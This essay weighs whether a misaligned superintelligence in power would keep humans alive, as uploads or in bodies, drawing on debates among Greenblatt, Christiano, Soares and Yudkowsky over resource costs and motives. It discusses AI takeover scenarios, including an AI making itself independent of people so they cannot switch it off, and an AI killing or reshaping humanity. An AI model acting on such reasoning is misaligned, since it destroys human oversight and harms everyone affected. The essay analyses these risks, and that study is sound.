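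Memory and communication between chips now limit such models more than arithmetic does. In theory, the 100,000 chips in the first version of xAI's Colossus cluster can do about 10²⁰ operations a second, enough for a hundred spiking-network uploads. But memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips have improved more slowly than arithmetic. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and the American El Capitan in 2024, the speed of leading supercomputers rose about 42,000-fold and their memory only 540-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a simplified mouse brain model that needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One recent Nvidia chip is fast enough to run it but has only 0.288 terabytes.

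### A computer the size of a planet

These difficulties look much smaller for a civilisation or superintelligence that can turn planets into computers. Bostrom cites an estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with about the mass of a large planet, and uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for a single human mind. The lower figure comes from Moravec, who estimated the computing needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain. The higher figure is based on the number of synapses and how often they carry signals.

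Suppose the host uploads all 8 billion people now alive and runs them at full speed. At the top of Bostrom's range, they would together need 8 × 10²⁶ operations a second, less than one part in 10¹⁵ of the planet-sized computer's capacity. One second of the computer's full capacity would be enough to run them all for more than 30 million years.

Bostrom also estimated the computation needed to run every human mind that has ever existed. The 2003 version of his paper multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, and gives a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The correct product is about 10³⁴ to 10³⁷. The error doesn't affect his argument, since even the top of the corrected range would occupy the planet-sized computer for only about 15 millionths of a second. The 2001 draft's total was ten times lower than the published one because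 it used 3 million seconds a year.

The conclusion holds even if brains are much harder to simulate. If the host has to follow the voltages along every neuron, at 10²² operations a second for each person, 8 billion uploads take up less than a ten-billionth of the machine. If it has to track the states and locations of proteins, they take up a little under 1%, which is a substantial share. Uploads become impractical only if the host has to follow every molecule, because Ines alone would then need ten planets.

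A host could start with a computer much smaller than a planet. Bostrom also cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube that would carry out 10²¹ instructions a second. Counting an instruction as one operation, that is enough for 10,000 uploads at the top of Bostrom's range. Everyone alive would fit into 800,000 cubes, with a total volume of roughly a cubic metre, excluding the power supply and cooling. Both this computer and the planet-sized one depend on technology that exists only as designs.

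### Energy

Physics sets a minimum energy use for ordinary computing. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. The number of bits erased per operation depends on the computer's design, but a hundred is a reasonable guess for illustration. An upload that takes 10¹⁷ operations a second would then use at least 0.03 watts. The minimum for uploads of all 8 billion people would be about 240 megawatts, a quarter of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

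Real hardware uses far more energy than this minimum. Nvidia's H100, the chip in the first Colossus cluster, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation takes roughly two million times the minimum energy.

At that rate Ines would draw 70 kilowatts, and running everyone as uploads would take nearly thirty times as much power as humanity uses today. A living body runs on about 100 watts, although growing its food takes far more power in sunlight. On today's chips, an upload could easily use more energy than the person it came from.

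Better chips would reverse this only if emulations can be fairly coarse. At 10²² operations a second, even a computer using the minimum energy per operation would draw 3 kilowatts to run Ines, thirty times what her body used. A brain uses about 20 watts, and by Landauer's principle it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* records a conversation between Carlsmith and Christiano, then at OpenAI, about whether we can use the principle to work out how much computing a brain does. The principle gives some reason to hope that the more extravagant estimates are too high. But imitating one physical event in software can take a great many operations, so the brain's low energy use doesn't guarantee that an emulation will need little energy.

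Even at 70 kilowatts each, 8 billion uploads would use less than two trillionths of the Sun's power output.

### From a stored scan to a preserved Earth

Storing Ines as a scan uses fewer resources than any other way of keeping her. The host needs storage space and, occasionally, energy to check the data for errors and copy it to new hardware, but it doesn't have to run the scan.

Running an upload slowly takes slightly more resources than storing it. At a thousandth of normal speed, Ines needs a thousandth of the operations each second, and her town can slow down with her, so she wouldn't notice. She would live through one day while nearly three years passed outside. Each day of her life would still take the same total number of operations, spread over a longer time. She would also need as much memory as before, unless the host kept her in storage most of the time and ran her in short bursts.

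An upload running at full speed with a world around her comes next, followed by a living body, which needs air, food and shelter. Preserving the Earth takes the most resources, because the host has to leave a whole planet more or less alone.

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that keeping people only as uploads might use about a trillionth of the resources an AI could ever reach, or less. He thought preserving the Earth would probably take under a billionth, and keeping people alive in shelters would fall somewhere in between. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so these are order-of-magnitude guesses.

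Greenblatt's cost estimates may seem high, given that 8 billion uploads need less than one part in 10¹⁵ of a single planet-sized computer. They are high because Greenblatt thinks the main cost is delay. A superintelligence that wants as many resources as possible will try to spread to other galaxies, but the universe is expanding, so the later it sets off, the fewer galaxies it can reach. The upkeep of a few billion people hardly matters compared with that loss. Greenblatt says the superintelligence could even give humanity an entire star a few decades later, at a cost of far less than one part in 10²⁰ of all galactic resources.

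Rescuing people would delay the host because its early growth would otherwise kill them. Its factories might boil the oceans, for example. Greenblatt imagines the host expanding at full speed until it has enough industry to build shelters, pausing where necessary while it moves everyone inside, and then carrying on. He thinks this would probably take less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact would mean doing more of the early growth in space, which he thinks would delay the host by less than three years and probably less than one.

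Uploading doesn't avoid the delay, since the AI still has to find and scan everyone before its factories kill them. In the discussion under the notes, Greenblatt therefore guessed that once the AI is securely in power, living bodies would cost between one and a thousand times as much as uploads.

By his own figures, if a year's delay loses the host a billionth of its resources, a delay of about nine hours loses a trillionth. Uploading everyone would therefore take a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve Earth only if scanning delayed the expansion by no more than about nine hours. The host could scan people while its factories grew elsewhere, so the delay might be much shorter than the scanning. But if its scanners were slow, it might do better to put people in shelters first and scan them later, when it had computers and machinery to spare.

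The delay also means that the less demanding options require nearly the same resources. A host that wants everyone's scan has to round up and scan everyone, whether it then stores the data or runs it. Running the uploads at full speed adds almost nothing to the total.

### Doubts about the price

One commenter found it implausible that uploads would save so little, because supporting people in bodies for generations seemed to take far more resources than storing them without running them. Greenblatt replied that the upkeep was tiny in both cases and the delays were comparable. The commenter was partly persuaded, but worried that an AI that spared the Earth would have to start its expansion from the Moon and Mercury, where delays might be harder to avoid. Neither calculated in detail how long that would take, although the estimate for preserving the Earth depends on it.

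Another commenter estimated how much computing a host would lose by keeping a person alive in a body. The commenter assumed that matter can do at least 10³⁵ operations a second per kilogram, and that a comfortable life ties up 8,000 kilograms, a hundred times the person's own weight. The host would then forgo about 10³⁹ operations for every second of that life. The commenter compared this to three billion years of work by all the computers that now exist, and concluded that a misaligned AI would not keep people in bodies.

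The calculation relies on a computer that does an extraordinary number of operations per kilogram. Bostrom's planet-sized machine does fewer than 10¹⁸ operations a second per kilogram, even if it weighs no more than the Earth. At that rate, the matter that supports one living person could run about 10,000 uploads at the top of his range. That would save a lot of matter, but computers that do more per kilogram would also make everything else the host owns more productive, so the share taken up by people would stay the same. Setting aside 8,000 kilograms for each of 8 billion people would use about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

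Other commenters pointed out, and Greenblatt agreed, that the absolute amounts are still huge. A billionth of everything the host could reach might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. Whether a host would give up that much depends on whether its concern for people scales with fractions of its resources or with absolute amounts.

Another objection was that an AI might keep its uploads paused, because storing them takes fewer resources than running them. Greenblatt accepts that an upload who is never restarted is dead. But running some of them would take so few resources on a cosmic scale that he expects an AI to do it if it has any motive to. An AI with no such motive would save a little by leaving them all in storage.

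Greenblatt's figures also depend on the host being patient and having no serious rivals. An impatient host might value immediate growth so highly that a short delay would lose it more than a millionth of everything it wants. If several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down, one that stopped to rescue people might lose a substantial share of its resources to the others, even though running the uploads would take little computing.

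## Would a slight concern for people be enough to keep them?

Even a patient host with no rivals will keep people only if it has some reason to, even if they use very few resources. Suppose first that it has none. It has no use for people and doesn't care whether they live, though it doesn't hate them or want to hurt them.

### A host that doesn't care at all

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that the abundance of matter and energy elsewhere wouldn't make such a host leave us alone, because it could use ours too. It could mine the asteroids and also burn the forests, as long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to harvest them. He recalls, from an old calculation he hadn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same patch. That extra energy might let the host launch its probes sooner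 and so reach more galaxies. The host would also want the Sun's output, and surrounding the Sun with collectors would freeze the Earth even if the host never touched anyone.

Soares adds that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. Humanity alone might not threaten the host, but a second superintelligence could. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to catch every attempt to build one.

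This is the weaker part of his case. Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human fed. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* pointed out that the host could destroy our technology, since eight billion people without it wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. But most of them would probably starve without modern supply chains.

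An indifferent host would have much less reason to get rid of an upload like Ines than to get rid of a living person. A dark sky wouldn't hurt her, because she runs on the host's own power supply. She can't build a rival from inside a simulated town unless the host gives her a connection to the outside, and the host can inspect everything she does or pause her while it thinks. She also uses very little energy.

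But that doesn't help Ines much. A living person already exists and will go on living until the host prevents it, even by accident. An upload exists only if somebody scans a brain and runs the result, and an indifferent host wouldn't bother. If people had already uploaded themselves when it came to power, it would delete them as soon as it had another use for the memory. Deleting Ines would take almost no effort, far less than burning a forest, which requires machinery. An indifferent host would contain human minds only if they were useful, somebody paid for them, or it made them unintentionally.

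The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes the same point with horses. According to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. A few horses stayed useful, and people kept others because they loved them. If people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper to own, more fun to ride and more affectionate, the decline would have been steeper. A superintelligence could make artificial people. If it liked people only for their conversation, it could invent characters who talked better than Ines and didn't need a house or a river.

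The comparison with horses is less discouraging about whether a slight concern would be enough. Most people do nothing for horses, which survive because a small minority loves them enough to pay for their hay. A superintelligence with a single goal would have nothing like this minority, but one with many different drives might have a few that lead it to keep people.

### Why a tiny preference might decide the matter

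Paul Christiano, one of Soares's main opponents since early in this dispute, made this case in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us*. He guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He argued that even a tiny preference about whether people live would matter more to the AI than such a small gain. Soares had explained what an indifferent AI would do, but Christiano thought the real question was whether an AI would be indifferent.

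Christiano compared this with how humans behave. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humans would together spend far more than that to preserve the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to show respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks preferences form in a messy way, and that an AI could come in many ways to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He could see the chance of such concern being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

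Christiano noted that the argument works in both directions, since a tiny dislike of people would also outweigh the resources. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that active motives to kill people, or to do something equally bad to them, contribute about an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. He thinks training could leave an AI with odd preferences about humans, because they are so prominent in it, but that an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than a wish about the humans now alive. That reasoning would count equally against a special fondness for those humans. It leaves room for a more general principle, such as respecting the wishes of whoever already exists, which is the kind of concern Greenblatt mainly has in mind.

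Greenblatt expects a slight concern for people to appear by default, even if developers do no more to align their AIs than is good for business. His evidence is that humans have some of this concern, although it is a very specific thing for a mind to want. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes replied that this generalises from a single example, and that minds with a different history should have different desires. The commenter also asked whether alignment should be fairly easy if Greenblatt is right, since developers would only have to amplify a concern that was already there. That inference seems too quick, because a drive that controls a billionth of an AI's resources is very far from one that controls the rest, and nobody knows how to strengthen a drive by a factor of a billion without changing its content.

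Training on human writing may be a better reason to expect some concern, since humans are central to almost everything people write. Another commenter on the notes, who was otherwise pessimistic, expected most AIs from Earth to prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them. Somebody commenting on *But why would the AI kill us* asked Soares why language models that seem to care about people aren't evidence against his view. Soares answered that a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. He compared this to monkeys, which often act in ways that spread their genes, and will sometimes sacrifice themselves for enough close relatives, but have no concept of genetic fitness to pursue.

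The monkey example is a good reason to doubt that a kind-sounding model has the right goals in the right proportions, but a weaker reason to think that it has no concern for people at all, since monkeys do care about their young. Christiano's argument requires only a slight concern for people.

### How likely is it?

Greenblatt guesses in the Redwood Research notes that there is perhaps an 85% chance that a misaligned AI in power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If it did, he gives about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that one exists and is enough is roughly 70%. Impatience and races between AIs account for some of that 20%. The AI might also never get round to it. People and organisations are very bad at carrying out small priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, and Greenblatt thinks it plausible,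 though unlikely, that an AI would be too. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would have a large motive, enough to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to keeping people alive, which would probably overcome most of these obstacles.

The 85% covers trade with others as well as kindness, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of concern alone. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AIs care about the relevant kind of trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. By his own figures for the resources lost through delay, giving up a ten-billionth would allow a delay of about five weeks. That might be long enough to build shelters or scan everyone, but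 probably not to move the host's early industry off the Earth.

If these two chances were independent and unconditional, they would combine to 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But the 75% is conditional, and Greenblatt agreed that the two chances are correlated, because both depend partly on how common kindness is among powerful minds. The combined figure should therefore be lower than 84%.

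These are all personal guesses, and they have changed over time. In the 2023 discussion under *But why would the AI kill us*, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, while he thought Soares's position implied 99%. In the same discussion, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in power would kill more than 99% of people. He later edited this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half.

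He has since become a little more pessimistic about industrial expansion. His Redwood Research notes gave about a 25% chance that it would kill a large share of humanity, and in the later comment he gave perhaps a 35% chance that it would kill more than half. One of his critics put the chance that real niceness saves people at 25% at most, and personally thought it was much lower. Another thought there was about a 50% chance that a superintelligence would end up pursuing only its strongest motive, in which case a slight concern for people wouldn't help them.

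### The billionaire's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight the host would lose by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so the host would lose that share of its sunlight. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had $170 billion at the time. The same share of his fortune is about $77, and he would not send you that much just because he could easily afford it.

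Running uploads would take much less energy than Earth receives in sunlight. Even on today's chips, 8 billion of them would use a share of the Sun's output equivalent to about 25 cents of Arnault's fortune. But Arnault won't send you even 25 cents without some reason to, and a superintelligence would likewise need some reason to keep the uploads running.

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his total giving at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's example. Another thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction, and that humanity's request is more like this than like a stranger asking for cash. A third added that people are only asking to keep what they already have.

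A sceptical commenter answered with an imaginary speech in which a future AI says humans are only one of its many predecessors, and if it gives them an Earth, every earlier AI model will want one too. Humans kept no continent for the other apes, it says, and spared a few parks when it suited them. If the AI wants humans for research, it can simulate them with far fewer resources and reset them to whichever year is most interesting. Somebody replied that humans are unusual among those predecessors because they built the first AIs.

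Yudkowsky made the comparison to answer people who think the Solar System is so large that even an uncaring superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. He didn't mean it to settle whether a superintelligence would care. He wrote that what Arnault would do depends almost entirely on what he wants, and very little on his wealth. Christiano and Greenblatt would agree that a superintelligence has to want to keep people. They argue that a weak wish could be enough because keeping people would take so few of its resources.

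A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a more serious objection to that argument, that an AI might care about people a little but not enough to keep them alive. Suppose an AI would pay a dollar for your survival. In an economy that is taking the Earth apart, the planet no longer provides air and food for free. Somebody has to manufacture them and build a habitat to hold them, which costs more than a dollar.

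### A slight preference or a fixed share

Greenblatt and his critics disagree largely about what it means to care a little. A commenter on his Redwood Research notes doubted that a slight preference would make the host give up even a billionth of its resources, since that might be a whole galaxy. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and have no wish for variety, you buy only peaches rather than filling 1% of your pantry with apples. The commenter thought slight preferences would lose in the same way by default, and would count only if the AI had some extra mechanism that protected them.

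Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming a taste for variety. He used "slight caring" to mean that the AI would set aside a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even after learning how much it had. He contrasted this with a preference that depends on what else the AI could do with those resources. An AI with only the second kind of preference might sincerely prefer that people survive and still let them die to gain another galaxy.

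Suppose a host can reach a billion galaxies. Suppose also, in line with Greenblatt's rough guesses, that it would have to give up a billionth of them, or one galaxy, to preserve the Earth, and a trillionth, or a thousandth of a galaxy, to keep everyone as uploads.

A linear maximiser values each extra galaxy as much as the one before. Suppose it can fill a billion galaxies with whatever it likes best, each worth 1 point, and the survival of humanity, in bodies or as uploads, is worth 0.01 points. If it ignores people, it scores 1,000,000,000. If it preserves the Earth, it gives up 1 point to gain 0.01 and scores 999,999,999.01. If it uploads everyone, it gives up only 0.001 points to gain the same 0.01 and scores 1,000,000,000.009. Uploading scores highest, so it scans everyone and takes the Earth apart.

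Now suppose the host discovers that it can reach a trillion galaxies, a thousand times as many as before. The loss from uploading everyone comes mainly from delay, so it grows in proportion to what the host can reach, and is now a whole galaxy. The host would be giving up 1 point to gain 0.01, so it lets everybody die, even though it was willing to save people when it could reach fewer galaxies.

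Another host sets aside two billionths of its resources for people. If it has a billion galaxies, it sets aside two and needs one of them to preserve the Earth. If it has a trillion, those numbers become 2,000 and 1,000. Either way, it has set aside enough to leave everyone where they are.

| Host | A billion galaxies within reach | A trillion galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maximiser | Uploads everyone | Keeps nobody |
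| Host with a fixed share for people | Can preserve the Earth | Can preserve the Earth |

Greenblatt predicts something like the fixed share, and points to human behaviour. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. People often care about how they treat those who already exist, as well as how the universe's matter ends up arranged. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement would have no reason to favour humans, who happened to be using the matter first.

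His critics doubt that human behaviour is a good guide. One said that humans, and minds made up of many competing parts, might give each concern a share of their resources, but that this model fits agents produced by reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it for success) badly. Another called the idea absurd, arguing that a mind so insensitive to scale would lose many of its general abilities. The second objection is hard to accept. A charitable foundation can give away 5% of its endowment every year and still invest the other 95% as ruthlessly as anyone. Likewise, a host could know exactly how much a galaxy was worth and still choose not to spend the last billionth of its resources on itself.

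A better objection in the same discussion under the Redwood Research notes is that the host might have an enormous number of small concerns, each about as strong as its concern for people. If it had a billion of them and gave each a billionth of its resources, it would have nothing left for its main goals, so it would presumably have to cut some. Greenblatt's opponent thought this at least as likely as a host that reserves one share for humanity, with nothing competing for it.

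A slight preference for keeping people is also more likely to be overridden in a long plan. It might occasionally be enough to sway a single snap decision about the Earth, but colonising the galaxies would take a great many decisions, and the AI could reconsider at each one. Suppose it had a 5% chance of dropping people from the plan at each of a hundred steps, and never put them back. Only about one such plan in 170 would still include them at the end. This is a reason not to trust an AI's quick answer about what it would do, though the problem wouldn't arise for an AI that had firmly committed to keeping people.

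### Concern for something that only resembles people

A host might care enough to spend resources on people and still not keep anyone we would recognise. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival. He compares this to humans who decide to preserve the natural environment and then rework it to end the suffering of wild animals, or to suit their own tastes. The result might be lovely, he suggests in the thread under *But why would the AI kill us*, but it would no longer be what they set out to preserve.

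*Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness is full of particular details, and that evolution produced it only because it happened to go along with leaving more descendants. A very different mind would probably fill in those details differently, and the result might be far from anything humans would call nice.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes listed some goals that an AI could adopt for the Earth, such as making it beautiful, maximising obedience to the law, or creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. The commenter asked why, if weak motives matter, we should expect the one we want rather than one of these. Greenblatt replied that the AI could do most such things to the planet and still keep humans alive elsewhere using few resources. This answer works for goals about the Earth, but it is less reassuring if the AI's goal concerns the people themselves.

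If the host began as an assistant and came out of training with a fondness for being helpful, it might run Ines for as long as it had power, and adjust her so that she always had another question about bridges and was always delighted with the answer. The resources required would not prevent this, and adjusting an upload would be easier than adjusting a woman with a body, because the host could edit Ines as data. Greenblatt counts changes this drastic as death when they happen without the person's informed consent.

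The concern could also narrow until it no longer applied to whole people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI that would prefer a world with one more happy human, all else being equal, but that really wanted one particular computation that happens in human brains. If it could do as it liked, it would cover the world in chips that imitated only that part of a brain, so it would contain a great deal of human-derived thinking but no whole person.

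A commenter on the Redwood Research notes remarked that a plush toy can satisfy a preference for a pet. In the same way, a host might even satisfy its wish for human company with characters that only behaved like people. The same commenter noticed that many human desires don't work this way. Parents who want their daughter to be safe are not satisfied by a convincing robot of her, because they want the daughter herself to be safe. A host with that sort of concern would have to make sure that the real Ines was still there and that its shortcuts hadn't stopped her from being conscious.

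Christiano would probably say that such outcomes show a host failing to respect what people want, and that respect for their wishes is one of the simpler forms concern could take. Soares and his allies see it as a narrow possibility among very many. Neither side has much evidence beyond human behavior. People sometimes leave other creatures alone because the creatures would prefer it, but they also breed pugs to have flat faces that can make it hard for the dogs to breathe.

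### Uploads or bodies

A superintelligence that cared slightly about people might still not upload them. Many people would want to keep their bodies, and Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence that respected their wishes would usually let them, because this would take few extra resources. It would upload people who regard uploading as death only if it had no better way to save them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* described another form of respect, in which an AI avoids trampling on any being that matters morally. Such an AI would have no urge to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone, so it would be unlikely to contain uploads unless people had asked for them.

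If the host values human minds existing and doing well, whatever they run on, uploads become more attractive because it could support many more minds with the same matter. One commenter under the Redwood Research notes concluded from this, with some discomfort, that on reflection they too would prefer a universe without biological humans. Greenblatt asked whether humans in control, faced with aliens who wanted to stay on their own planet, would really do something as bad as killing them. Another commenter thought humans might respect those aliens' preferences in most ways but upload them anyway because the benefits would be so large. A host could therefore upload everyone against their will without being especially callous.

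Some superintelligences would give up enough resources to keep people as uploads, but not enough to keep them in their bodies. The linear maximiser with a billion galaxies is one of these, because it would give up at most a hundredth of a galaxy for people. If it were willing to give up half a galaxy, it could delay for a month to build shelters, which would lose it about a twelfth of a galaxy. It would still choose uploads unless it placed some extra value on bodies. This holds only if scanning is quick.

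The number of creatures the AI cares about also matters. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes observed that an AI which cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as humans would need far more resources, because it would have to disentangle whole ecosystems to save them. Greenblatt thought AIs would naturally care more about what humans want, but the commenter replied that even a much smaller concern for each animal would add up, because there are so many of them. Sheltering every wild creature on Earth would take far more work than sheltering people, so a host might well scan what it could and simulate the forests.

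The superintelligence may not need to run anyone. If it only disliked the idea of humanity being lost for good, stored scans might be enough to satisfy it, just as a botanist who has frozen a rare plant's seeds may worry less about the field where the plant grows.

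## Would human minds be useful to a superintelligence?

A host that felt nothing for people might still keep some because they were useful. It could put them to work, ask for their advice, study them as evidence about history, or store them in case it needed them later. To be worth keeping for their usefulness, human minds would have to serve at least one of these purposes better than anything else the host could run on the same hardware.

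### Work

A newly powerful AI would probably need human workers for a while, because mines, power stations and chip factories depend on manual labor. In Asterisk's conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype of a humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. A superintelligence might do this much faster. Uploads have no bodies, and although Ines could steer a robot from her simulated town, the host could do that itself. A shortage of manual labor is therefore no reason to make uploads.

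*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI determined to preserve itself might want to end its dependence on people so that they could never switch it off. It might make a deal with them while it still needed them, but the deal would probably last only until it could take over.

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why weaker workers can still find work. Suppose that in an hour a purpose-built mind can design 100 bridges or answer 1,000 letters, while Ines, on the same amount of hardware, can design one bridge or answer 50 letters. She is worse at both, but she gives up 50 letters for every bridge she designs, while the purpose-built mind gives up only ten. She therefore has a comparative advantage in answering letters, and the two get more done together if she sticks to that.

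Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, object that this assumes an AI wouldn't replace humans with a better trading partner. An upload like Ines would be particularly easy to replace because she runs on the host's hardware. If the host deleted her and ran a second purpose-built mind in the same space, it would get 1,000 letters an hour instead of 50.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also quote a writer named Clark on why engines put Britain's horses out of work. There was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but eventually that wage was too low to pay for its feed. Ines would similarly lose her job once her work was worth less to the host than the power she used.

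The economist Robin Hanson hopes that people could instead live off their property, as pensioners do, if AIs were law-abiding enough to respect it. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that AIs could respect property rights and still ruin people by selling them addictive substances or talking them into one bad bargain after another. An upload who had to rent her own memory from the host would be especially vulnerable.

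### Advice

Some people expect a superintelligence to value human opinions because they would differ from its own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that it could get more varied advice by designing a wide range of AI minds, which could differ from one another far more than humans do and would use much less energy. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human help would improve a superintelligence's results. In chess, a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does alone.

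The best reason to ask Ines is that the host didn't design her. If it designs a thousand advisers, it may give them all the same blind spot, and then it would learn very little from their agreement. Ines's blind spots come from evolution and her own life, so they are probably different. Still, the host could get the same independence by letting minds evolve in simulated worlds without interfering. Even if it wanted human advisers in particular, it could probably learn everything humans can tell it about bridges from a few thousand of them.

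It wouldn't have to give them lives, either. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that happy, healthy, free people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. A host that wanted Ines's opinion could start a copy of her as she was just after a good night's sleep, question it for an hour and delete it. That would take less than 1/400,000 of the computing needed to run her for fifty years.

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people start with an outcome they would like and then look for reasons why an AI might want it too. This is a fair warning, but an argument can be sound even if it began as wishful thinking.

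While preparing his survey with Yampolskiy, Sotala wrote a LessWrong post, *Wanted: "The AIs will need humans" arguments*, asking for reasons to think that an AI that destroyed humanity would lose something essentially irreplaceable, rather than just somebody to trade with. He had found only two sources for such arguments. One was Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce.

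Readers also discussed the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who thought Gödel's incompleteness theorem showed that human minds could not be machines. According to the theorem, any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, but Lucas argued that a human can see that the statement is true. One commenter called this argument entirely broken, and another joked that machines might keep humans on "truth farms" to judge such statements. Even if Lucas were right, a superintelligence would have no reason to keep uploads for this purpose, because an upload is a program and no program could have the insight.

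### Rerunning history

Humans are harder to replace as evidence about humanity. One commenter on Sotala's post claimed that a broad range of superintelligences would preserve their history and run simulations of it, because they might one day meet aliens. Aliens could be a superintelligence's most serious threat, so it would want to know beforehand what they might be like, and its own origins would be some of its best evidence. The commenter thought this applied even to an AI that wanted only gold atoms, but didn't claim it applied to all superintelligences, or even to 99% of those that people were likely to build.

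History has happened only once, so it is hard to tell which parts of it were luck. The philosopher Preston Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* describes simulations that obey the laws of nature and allow different starting conditions as the "holy grail" for many forms of research, because they could help answer questions about what would otherwise have happened. A host could run the twentieth century ten thousand times and record how often people went on to build a superintelligence and what goals it had.

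In Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, Bostrom suggests that simulating history would take much less time and far fewer resources than repeating it physically. A superintelligence wouldn't have to simulate every molecule, but it might have to simulate every neuron in every brain, and then the simulated people would think and feel as we do. If cruder models were accurate enough, it could do the research without creating anyone.

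Other commenters on Sotala's post doubted that this motive would lead the host to keep humans for long. One thought a single generation would provide more than enough data. Another suggested that the host could better study AIs, which would exist anyway and can be much more diverse than humans, or life forms designed to test particular hypotheses. It could also raise some humans and experiment on them. The original commenter replied that a host that studied only other kinds of life would miss some of the most interesting parts of its own origins. This commenter thought humans were such a deep clue that they might remain worth studying for billions of years.

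The suggestion about AIs is a good one, since any aliens the host meets may already have handed control to machines. But the host would then want to know what sorts of superintelligence evolved species tend to build, and human history would be its only example. So it would have the most reason to rerun the last few decades before its own creation.

The people in such a simulation would not necessarily have long or pleasant lives, as one commenter pointed out. For most of history, people were poor and many died young, and an accurate simulation would have to include that. Bostrom suggested that a simulation might also end early. If the people in it were about to build superintelligences of their own, the host might stop it because simulating those as well could take too much computing power.

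Ines might not be in the simulation. Bostrom doesn't expect researchers to repeat one particular history exactly, and a small change in 1900 would probably mean her parents never met. But if the simulation started in the year of her scan, the host could include her scan and everyone else's in the starting conditions. She would then live through a slightly different future in each run.

### How many times would it rerun history?

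One commenter accepted that a superintelligence would want to predict hostile aliens, but expected this to use only a tiny share of an interstellar civilisation's resources. As the superintelligence devoted more computing to modelling aliens, each extra unit would produce fewer insights, and fewer still that it could act on. A rough calculation shows how much this would limit the number of simulated people.

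The host should keep rerunning history until the next rerun would be worth less than the computing it takes. At the top of Bostrom's range, a planet-sized computer takes about 15 millionths of a second to simulate everyone who has ever lived. If the first rerun is worth as much to the host as a day of that computer's time, it is worth about 5.8 billion times the computing it takes.

 That day is an invented figure, and the number of reruns depends even more on how quickly their value falls.

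If each rerun is worth half as much as the one before, the host stops after 33 reruns. If the value falls with the square of the number of reruns, so that the tenth is worth a hundredth as much as the first, it stops after about 76,000. That pattern roughly fits a host that wants to know how often something happens, if doubling the error quadruples the harm to the host. If the tenth rerun is worth a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth, and so on, the host stops after about 5.8 billion.

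| Value of the tenth rerun, compared with the first | Number of reruns | Time on a planet-sized computer | Human lives simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a five-hundredth (halves each time) | 33 | Half a thousandth of a second | 3.3 trillion |
| A hundredth | 76,000 | About a second | 7.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| A tenth | 5.8 billion | One day | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |

If the first rerun were worth a thousand times more, the host would run 43 in the first case, 2.4 million in the second and 5.8 trillion in the third.

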